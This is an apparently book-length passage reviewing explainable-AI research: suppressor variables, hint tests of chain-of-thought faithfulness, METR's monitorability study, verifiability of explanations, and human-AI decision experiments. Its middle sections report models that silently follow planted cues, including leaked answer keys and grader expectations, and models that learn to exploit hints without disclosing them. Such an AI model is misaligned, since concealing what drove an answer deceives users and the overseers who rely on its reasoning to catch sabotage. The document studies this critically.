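An attribution can also describe the model correctly and still mislead the person reading it. Suppose a blood test measures a marker of disease, but the reading drifts with the temperature of the laboratory. The reading is then d + t, where d is the true level of the marker and t is the drift. A good model subtracts the drift to recover d:

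(d + t) − t = d

Temperature has a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the blood reading's, although temperature is unrelated to who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Stefan Haufe and his co-authors have studied this problem for years. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that most of the popular methods they analyzed give some importance to the suppressor in a problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactuals have the same problem. It may be true that the model would not have predicted disease if the laboratory had been two degrees warmer, but heating the laboratory would not improve anyone's health.

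*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a doctor who sees that a model gives high importance to something unrelated to the disease and wrongly decides that the model cannot be trusted. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the doctor finds it implausible.

The paper argues that an explanation should highlight only features with an actual statistical relationship to the outcome. This would help the doctor, but it would hide from an engineer that the model will fail if the laboratory's thermometer breaks. One list of scores cannot reliably serve both the engineer, who needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, and the doctor, who wants to learn about the disease. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice.

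All of these failures can happen by accident, but Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations.

### Reasons that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, with no separate software. Many write a chain of thought, a series of steps before the final answer, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that almost a quarter of them, including 16 of the 42 medical papers, treated these chains as a way to interpret the model.

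A model produces its chain of thought the same way it produces any other text, and the text doesn't show the computation behind each word. It may therefore leave out something important, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers check for such omissions with a hint test. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

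Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by adding biasing features, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, to a set of reasoning problems. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their explanations did not mention these features. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the experiment as a comparison of similar cases that differed in a feature that affected the answer but appeared in none of the explanations.

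*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. But when Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of cue, all pointing to wrong answers. Five of the kinds were text, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer that one of these text cues suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied greatly with the kind of cue but little with the model's size.

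| Cue in the question | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% |

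In about three cases out of ten, a reader would have seen an argument for a wrong answer with no sign of what had prompted that answer. The models were least likely to mention the cues that most resemble everyday conversation, such as an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. They come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words and counted any match as an acknowledgment, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor cue, the two procedures gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent with Young's main judge, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit and his criteria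 looser, and that the model may have been updated in the meantime.

Many users read only the final answer, which mentions the cue less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the information. That may go too far, since a short answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, but either way, users who read only the final answer usually don't learn about the cue.

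### Whether silence about a cue means that the reasoning is false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can align with that process and still omit parts of it, as any short text about a large network must.

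Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the explanations failed it. They then replaced each failed explanation with three dots to see whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the explanation had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the cue. For example, a cue can lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which can then lead it to the wrong answer. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model.

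Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts made little difference when the cue was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples. The result for the first model supports the idea that it was selective in what it mentioned, but this is little help to someone who reads only one explanation. An explanation that leaves out the one thing that decided the answer misleads the reader, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

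A stronger reply is that the test uses hints a model can take in without writing anything down. A hint such as "a professor says the answer is A" therefore has no particular reason to appear in the text. If the model has to work something out in several steps, it needs to write them down. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out the steps.

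In 21,272 runs with difficult clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned a clue. This standard is more lenient than the usual one, because it counts reasoning as faithful if the steps are there, even when the model gives a false account of where they came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. That prompt may have made them more likely to mention the clues, but the results held up with other prompts meant to encourage some concealment.

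METR then gave another language model the problem and the written reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 percent of the cases where a clue had been used and correctly identified 96.2 percent of the cases where none had. It did about as well with simple clues, which the reasoning often did not acknowledge. It probably helped that the problems were difficult, since a correct answer without a proper derivation is easy to notice.

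These results are encouraging for developers who want to detect complicated misbehavior, such as planned sabotage, which is METR's main concern. They are less reassuring for a loan officer who asks a language model about an applicant. A bias against certain surnames requires no complex reasoning, so the model can apply it without writing it down. The model could also justify a refusal with a sensible argument about debt and income that has no missing step to reveal the bias.

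### Complete explanations and simple ones

Most users cannot follow a faithful explanation of a complex model, and an explanation simple enough to follow gives them a false sense of understanding. Afroogh and colleagues call this the deep-superficial paradox.

A complete account of a model with 20 inputs could need a number for each of about a million combinations of inputs, while a typical display shows about ten numbers. Afroogh and colleagues add that simplified explanations tend to be least accurate for cases close to the model's cutoff. A loan officer is most likely to want an explanation for applicants in that range.

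One could object that all useful scientific explanations simplify. For example, the rule that dropped objects fall at the same rate whatever their weight ignores air resistance. But physicists know that it fails for feathers, and anyone can test the rule.

The objection shows that a simple explanation can be true. The statement "If this applicant's debt were up to 2,000 dollars higher and nothing else changed, the predicted risk would rise" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can still be entirely accurate. The bank can test it by running the model on a few altered applications. But most explanation software shows the officer only a score for debt, without the range in which the score holds or the likely size of the error, so the officer cannot tell whether this applicant is one of the exceptions.

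Part of the dilemma remains if a refusal depended on 15 features acting together. The bank could make many short, true statements about the model's behavior, but none would fully explain the refusal. An officer who insisted on a short reason would get one that left out something important. How serious this is depends on the model. For credit data like FICO's, a single decision tree performs as well as the opaque models, so the bank could avoid the problem by using the tree.

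Critch and Krueger (2020) warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the natural-language explanations a system generates are sometimes rationalizations, which do not match how it made its decision. They argue that explanations should serve "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". Developers who optimize explanations merely to convince people are in effect training the system to deceive those people whenever it has made a mistake.

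If training rewards convincing explanations, it will often reward honest ones when the system's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, an honest explanation may expose the error and lose the reward, while a misleading one that hides the error earns it. Critch and Krueger offered this as a warning and did not test it. According to Young, Chen and colleagues later found that models rewarded for answers that exploited a hint learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. That training rewarded the answers and not the explanations, so the result shows only that models can learn to exploit a hint without learning to disclose it.

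A bank could create the same incentive without training a model. If it tested several explanation formats and kept the one that led officers to accept the most recommendations, it would be selecting for persuasiveness, and officers would be more likely to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

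## Checking an answer compared with understanding how it was produced

A loan officer can have a completely faithful explanation of a model's advice and still not know whether to follow it. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this is usually the case. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. Most explanations describe how the model arrived at its answer, which rarely helps anyone check it.

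Fok and Weld judge explanations by a demanding standard, complementary performance, which means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. If explanations lead people to accept every suggestion from a model much more accurate than they are, their accuracy will rise, but only to the level the model would reach without them. The thesis covers only decisions about individual cases, and Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help developers debug a model or auditors examine it.

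On this view, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to how the answer was produced. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Someone else can still use that justification to check the answer, even though it does not describe how the person found it. The weights of a large linear model, by contrast, describe exactly how it makes its predictions, but nobody can tell from them whether a prediction is correct.

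### The maze and the certificate

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and if the answer is yes, it draws the path. A person can then check the answer by following the line and looking for walls, which takes much less time than solving the maze. Without the drawing, the person must either solve the maze or trust the model.

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Nobody knows a fast general method of solving NP-complete problems, but a proposed solution, which computer scientists call a certificate, is quick to check. One such problem is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colorings, but if it has 300 links, checking a given coloring takes at most 300 comparisons. Machine-checked proofs depend on the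 same difference between finding and checking.

The comparison is loose because a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly, but it holds for people, who find the search slow and the check fast. Mazes and certificates also share a weakness, since the check can confirm a "yes" answer but not a "no". A drawn path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the maze has a solution. A path that runs through a wall shows only that this path fails, because another one may work. If the model answers "no", it has no path to draw, so people have nothing to check.

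The loan officer has a similar problem after discovering that the missed payment belongs to a stranger. The error shows that the model's recommendation to refuse the loan was based on wrong information, but it does not show that the applicant will repay.

### Whether the evidence answers the question

Suppose a maze has three exits and a model is asked which is closest to the entrance. The model chooses one and draws a path to it. A person can check that the path is open, but to check the answer they also need the distances to the other two exits. Fok and Weld predict that showing only the path to the chosen exit would not lead to complementary performance, while showing the shortest path to every exit would. Even then, if the maze had loops, a person could easily measure the three paths but would have to trust that no shorter ones exist, because that is hard to see.

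Fok and Weld also predict that an incomplete explanation can be enough. A drawing of 90 percent of the path to the exit would still save most of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports an experiment on a related task, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. However, the experiment was based on almost the reverse idea, that leaving something out would make people think harder, so the result does not show that a partial path helps by making the check easier.

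An explanation may also pass a check that is too weak to show whether it is correct. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports on a system that attempts the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. The system had to express its rule as a program that anyone could run on the examples. It found programs consistent with the examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but solved at most 68. So for at least 38 puzzles, it found a program that fit every example but did not produce the right answer for the new case.

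Highlighting the text behind a model's answer lets readers verify some answers but not others. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have determined the model's output, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to know its tone, so the highlighting saves no work and may mislead.

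Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of evidence for checking facts that a language model had extracted from articles about endangered animals. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, of which about 30 percent were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

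| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | About 40% |

The paragraphs saved time without making errors harder to notice. The explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed most of the wrong answers. The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a second AI would check whether the answer was correct. A vendor would create much the same situation by selling software that always justifies its own advice.

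Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of evidence. For lists and summaries, they were more accurate with the full article than with the explanations, and somewhat more accurate than with the paragraphs, though the second difference could have been due to chance. Three paragraphs can be enough to confirm a location, but a reader needs the rest of the article to check that a list of threats to an animal is complete.

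### Plausible but wrong, and right for the wrong reason

Feature scores and similar explanations sometimes expose a serious fault. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom lead to better decisions.

A model's decision may be plausible but wrong. High debt and two missed payments are sensible grounds for refusing a loan, so a loan officer who sees them has no reason to object, even if the applicant would have repaid. Most errors are probably like this, because a model that has learned real patterns will usually err for reasons that are good in other cases.

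The model may also be right for the wrong reason. For example, it may base a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung when the patient does have cancer. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the bad explanation will then miss the cancer. A more careful doctor will ignore both the explanation and the diagnosis and examine the scan from the beginning, but then the model has saved no time.

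Chance also limits how much an explanation can help. Whether a released prisoner reoffends depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as losing a job or meeting an old friend. Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain record reoffend, and nothing known at the time distinguishes them from the other 70 percent. The best prediction for each person is that they will not reoffend, and it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. No explanation can help a judge identify those cases in advance, because the information needed to do so does not exist yet.

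### What a perfect check would be worth

To see how much verification could add, suppose a model is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. The person can tell with certainty whether the model's answer is right. They accept it if it is, and otherwise solve the problem themselves. If the model's errors and the person's are independent, then

P(team is right) = a + (1 − a) × h

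Fok and Weld apply this to a task with 1,000 possible labels for each image and a model that is right only 10 percent of the time. Avery, who is right 80 percent of the time alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent with the model. Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent. Both do better with the model than alone, although it is far less accurate than they are. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, Avery would reach 96 percent.

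This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Avery already labels correctly every image that the model gets right, the model adds nothing and the team's accuracy stays at 80 percent. Imperfect checking also reduces the benefit. If Avery accepts all of the better model's correct answers but notices only half of its errors, the team is right 88 percent of the time instead of 96.

The formula also assumes that there are many possible answers, so that knowing one is wrong hardly helps to find the right one. But a loan officer has only two options, so an officer who could always tell when a recommendation was wrong would do the opposite and never make a mistake. No explanation of a lending model lets officers detect errors nearly that reliably.

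### Grading reliance by outcome or by strategy

Avery and Blake also show a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. By this definition, both rely on the model almost perfectly, yet one team is right 82 percent of the time and the other 55 percent. Blake's reliance counts as appropriate even when Blake replaces one wrong label with another.

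Grading reliance by outcome also makes the grade depend on luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the model recommends approving both, and the officer agrees. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this measure, the officer relied on the model appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, despite having the same information and making the same decision in both.

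Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the model is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. If a model is right 99.999 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, an unsure person should follow the model, and that choice is still appropriate if the model turns out to be wrong.

Someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy can do no better than always follow it or always ignore it, and neither leads to complementary performance. They can do better if they also know where the model is weak. For example, photographers override their camera's automatic exposure when they photograph snow because they know it underexposes bright scenes.

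The same approach could work in a bank. Suppose the model is right about 90 percent of employed applicants but only 60 percent of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of the total, and the officer is right about 80 percent of both groups. The model alone is right 84 percent of the time. If the officer follows it for employed applicants and decides the other cases personally, together they are right 88 percent of the time, without the officer verifying any recommendation or needing an explanation.

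Strategy-graded reliance is fairer to the person making the decision but harder for researchers to measure. Researchers need only the correct answers to grade by outcome, but to grade by strategy they also have to estimate how often the person and the model would each be right about cases of the same kind. The person making the decision has to make that estimate too, and Fok and Weld warn that the person and the model together may do worse if the estimate is poor.

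### Twenty-nine results and how they were sorted

As evidence, Fok and Weld present a table of earlier experiments, with one entry for each of 29 combinations of paper and task. For each entry, they mark whether the explanations let people verify the model's answer and whether the people and the model achieved complementary performance.

| Did the explanations enable verification? | Entries | Complementary performance |
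|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | Not in 21. In the other 3, people may have done as well with only the model's answer and confidence |

The five successes involved quiz questions, factual questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Most of the other entries used feature scores or highlighted words for tasks such as predicting reoffending, income, or loan defaults.

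The match between the two columns is unlikely to be luck. The chance that five entries picked at random from the 29 would be exactly the five successes is about one in 119,000. But the match is evidence for the thesis only if Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable without regard to the results. They don't describe any coding rules or a second rater who didn't know the outcomes, and they don't say how they chose the experiments.

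Some entries could have been classified differently. Two are about multiple-choice questions on long texts, with written reasons as explanations, but only one is classified as verifiable, and only that one succeeded. It let people question the model interactively, which may justify the difference, but a rater who did not know the results might have classified both the same way. Written arguments for answers to logic problems are classified as unverifiable, although people can often check a logical argument step by step.

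The choice of experiments in the table also raises doubts. Fok and Weld mention in their text that Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), who studied how people's intuition affects their reliance on AI, achieved complementary performance with explanations that revealed the model's errors, but they leave that experiment out of the table. The table is therefore better understood as an illustration of the thesis than as a test of it. Later meta-analyses cover many more experiments, but a fair test of the thesis would need a measure of verifiability that does not depend on whether the explanations helped.

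*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how well people judge a language model's answers when they see its reasons. Raters first judge each answer without the reasons, and then raters judge it with them. The answers are sorted into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average, over the four groups, of how often people judge correctly once they see the reasons. Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, even if the model is nearly always right.

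In a small test by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged answers to 40 mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without the model's reasons and 80.9 percent with them. The students could evidently solve most of the problems themselves, so they had little need for the reasons. The researchers also compared seven models, all now old, using language models as raters. The more accurate models tended to give reasons that were less useful for verification, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Rewriting the reasons in a clearer style did not reliably help. On factual questions, marking false claims with the help of a stronger model did help, which fits the idea that people need something independent to check an answer against.

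### Changing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, provide better evidence than the table because they controlled how hard the checking was. They regard over-reliance as a choice, since people can either accept the advice with no effort or work to check it and perhaps catch a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier.

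The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. People working alone in a pilot study were right 83.5 percent of the time, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80 percent. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

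The first study, with 340 people, used easy, medium and hard mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. With the suggestion alone, people accepted a larger share of the wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference to this over-reliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in hard ones by an estimated 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76). These figures appear to be on the log-odds scale, which would mean the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by more than four-fifths. An exploratory analysis found that the path also raised accuracy in hard mazes, compared with the suggestion alone.

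In the second study, 170 new participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They relied on wrong suggestions more than people with the highlighted path, by about 1.6 on the same scale in both medium and hard mazes. The written path was no better than no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference came from the effort needed to use it.

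The third study added two drawings that made mistakes more obvious. In one, the path stopped when it hit a wall. In the other, the path turned blue from the wall onward, and over-reliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw the blue path, and each faced about three wrong suggestions. This explanation is also unrealistic, since software that could recognize an illegal path would not need to recommend the exit it led to.

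In the fourth study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in half of the hard mazes and 50 cents in the other half. Over-reliance was 0.93 lower with the larger bonus. The amount could matter because it determines how much a person gains by checking the AI. The AI is wrong in 20 percent of the mazes. If a person can solve 80 percent of those, careful checking improves the chance of a correct answer by at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percentage points. That is worth 8 cents per maze with the large bonus and about a sixth of a cent with the small one. Each check is worth less as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, checking would be worth less than half a cent per maze even with the large bonus.

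In the last study, 76 people chose between doing mazes with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing them with an explanation too for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. People therefore seemed to value explanations for saving them effort.

These results support the view that the effort of checking matters, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Every correct suggestion came with a valid path and every wrong one with a path through a wall, so participants never saw an answer that was right for the wrong reason. The researchers note that methods such as SHAP do not show users whether a prediction is true. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool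 had been clinically validated.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia text, in which the explanation highlighted the answer. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they skimmed the text or searched for key words, even when it was five paragraphs long. Fok and Weld use highlighting an answer in a reliable text as their example of a verifiable explanation, but it apparently did little here because people could find the answer almost as easily without it. To be useful, an explanation must therefore make checking the answer much quicker than doing the task.

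### Three measures of an explanation's value

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to prove that an explanation has no value to a perfectly rational person, defined as someone who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome and always chooses the best action. Software computes the explanation from the case's features and the model's prediction, so a perfectly rational person who already has both learns nothing new from it.

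Explanations can therefore help only because real people do not fully use the information in front of them. The maze, for example, already contains the answer, and the drawn path makes it easier to find. The proof also assumes that the person's information stays the same. If an explanation prompts the loan officer to look up the original payment records, the officer gains information that was not in the application.

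Guo and colleagues define three measures of how much an explanation could help and how much it does:

theoretic value = R(features) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(features) − R(human decision)

behavioral value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average result a perfectly rational person would get from the information in brackets. With "nothing", this person knows only how common each outcome is. With "human decision", they see only what a real person decided without the explanation. B is the average result real people achieve.

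Suppose 60 percent of applicants repay, so approving everyone is right 60 percent of the time. The best possible use of the application data would be right 80 percent of the time. Officers are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 73 percent with one. Someone who saw only the officers' unaided decisions could do no better than follow them.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
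| Theoretic | 80 − 60 | 20 points |
| Human-complementary | 80 − 70 | 10 points |
| Behavioral | 73 − 70 | 3 points |

The explanation captured three of the ten points still available. If the second value had been close to zero, the bank could have known before any experiment that no explanation of these data would help its officers much. The first two values don't measure the quality of a particular explanation, so to compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well the rational person would do with the explanation alone. In a simulated medical decision based on chest X-rays, LIME and SHAP scores contained less useful information than similar past cases, and all of them contained far less than the patient data.

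Guo and colleagues then reanalyzed two published experiments. In one, people tried to recognize fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

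Guo and colleagues argue against Fok and Weld that verifiability makes an explanation useful only if the explanation itself reveals the true answer, and that focusing on verifiability ignores how explanations can help people use other information. The first part seems too strong. A path drawn through a maze doesn't reveal the answer by itself, since a person still has to compare it with the walls, and Fok and Weld count it as verifiable because it makes that comparison easy. The second part is more convincing. A notice that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't help officers verify any recommendation, but it could lead them to use their own knowledge in the right cases.

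### Objections to the thesis

Critics could reply that people don't need proof, because partial evidence of an error is often enough. For example, suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and an officer is right 70 percent of the time, regardless of the case. The explanation looks odd for half of the model's errors but for only 5 percent of its correct answers. If the officer decides the cases where it looks odd and accepts the model's advice on the rest, the team is right about 86 percent of the time, even though the officer hasn't verified any answer for certain.

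But if explanations look odd equally often for right and wrong answers, say in 20 percent of each, the same policy gives 78 percent, which is worse than following the model blindly. The benefit therefore depends on how much more often an explanation looks odd when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Fok and Weld can accept this, because they describe verification as a spectrum and require only that an explanation reduce the effort of verification enough. This makes their thesis more reasonable but harder to refute, since any explanation that helps must have provided some evidence about the answer. Their substantial claim is the empirical one that feature scores and similar explanations seldom provide enough evidence.

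Another objection is that faithful explanations may teach people something over many cases. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of explanations might learn that the model gives too much weight to short employment, and then know which refusals to question. Fok and Weld allow for this by limiting their argument to a single isolated decision, but most loan officers make thousands. The maze experiments could not show much learning, because they were short and participants got no feedback after the training phase. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies this gap in the research. Learning also requires knowing outcomes, and a bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

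The last objection is that some decisions have no correct answer to check. Fok and Weld draw on research on groups of people, which distinguishes intellective tasks from judgmental ones. In intellective tasks, such as puzzles and mathematics, a group needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it, as long as the others know enough to recognize it. In judgmental tasks, which involve values or taste, the group can only try to agree. Fok and Weld count loan applications and predictions of reoffending as judgmental tasks.

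This classification combines two difficulties. A borrower either repays or defaults, so a prediction about repayment has a correct answer, but that answer comes too late to help with the decision. There may be no correct answer to whether a comment is offensive, or to how much risk a bank should take to lend to people with short credit histories. For questions like these, researchers cannot say whether a person and a model together performed better until someone chooses a standard.

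People can still check part of such a decision. The officer can confirm that the income is correct, that the missed payments belong to the applicant, and that the bank's rules match the software's description of them. Fok and Weld also describe systems that present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. An officer using one of these systems could verify each piece of evidence, and would then have to decide how much it should count.

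## What experiments found when people decided with explanations

A loan officer who decides with a model's help may do better because an explanation improves the officer's judgment, or only because the model is accurate and the officer follows its advice. To tell which, researchers need to measure accuracy on the same kind of case for people alone, the model alone, people with the model's advice, and people with both the advice and an explanation.

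### Why a gain can be mere deference

If officers judge 65 percent of applicants correctly and a model judges 85 percent correctly, officers who toss a coin for each applicant, following the model on heads and their own judgment on tails, will be right 75 percent of the time. They gain 10 points without evaluating any of the model's recommendations, and would gain 20 by always following the model.

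*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in eight earlier experiments on explanations, the model alone did better than people using it. In one of them, people trying to recognize fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the model's suggestions and explanations, but the model alone was right 87 percent of the time. People would have done equally well by following the model in a random 65 percent of cases and their own judgment in the rest. In another experiment, on loan defaults, people alone scored 0 on a standardized scale, the model alone scored 1, and the two together scored 0.68.

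One possible cause of such deference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People can also over-rely on a model without this bias, as when an officer studies a wrong recommendation carefully and still finds it convincing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) trace over-reliance partly to people's belief that the system is superior to them.

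The final decision alone cannot show whether the advice had any influence. If an officer would have wrongly refused an applicant anyway, and the model also recommends refusal, the usual measure counts this as over-reliance although the advice changed nothing. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the advice, and let them revise. Many then calculate two ratios:

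relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

Suppose officers start with 40 wrong answers where the model is right, and correct 30 of them after seeing its advice, a ratio of 0.75. They also start with 20 right answers where the model is wrong, and keep 8 of them, a ratio of 0.4. The advice has improved 30 decisions and spoiled 12. A good explanation should raise both ratios. If an explanation raises the first and lowers the second, it may only have made people more likely to follow the model.

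### People and a model of similar ability

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and a model were about equally accurate, so that each would have a real chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the logic questions.

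Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. Some groups also saw highlights for the other possible answer, either every time or only when the model was unsure. For logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book. Everyone learned after each case whether they had been right, and the largest bonuses for the reviews went to people who did clearly better than the model.

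People working with the model were more accurate than either alone, a result called complementary performance. On beer reviews, participants were right 82 percent of the time alone and the model 84 percent, but participants who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. When the text supporting the recommended answer was highlighted, accuracy on beer reviews was 88 percent. Highlights chosen by a person did not lead to better accuracy than highlights chosen by the software.

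The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to be right when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see the model's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

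The confidence score was hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to the model's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the model made eight mistakes, seven of them on the 25 reviews where it was least confident. A participant who knew this could accept the confident recommendations and read the other reviews carefully. Showing the case for both answers on those uncertain reviews made people agree with the model less but did not significantly raise their accuracy. To be more accurate, they also had to reach the right answer after rejecting the model's.

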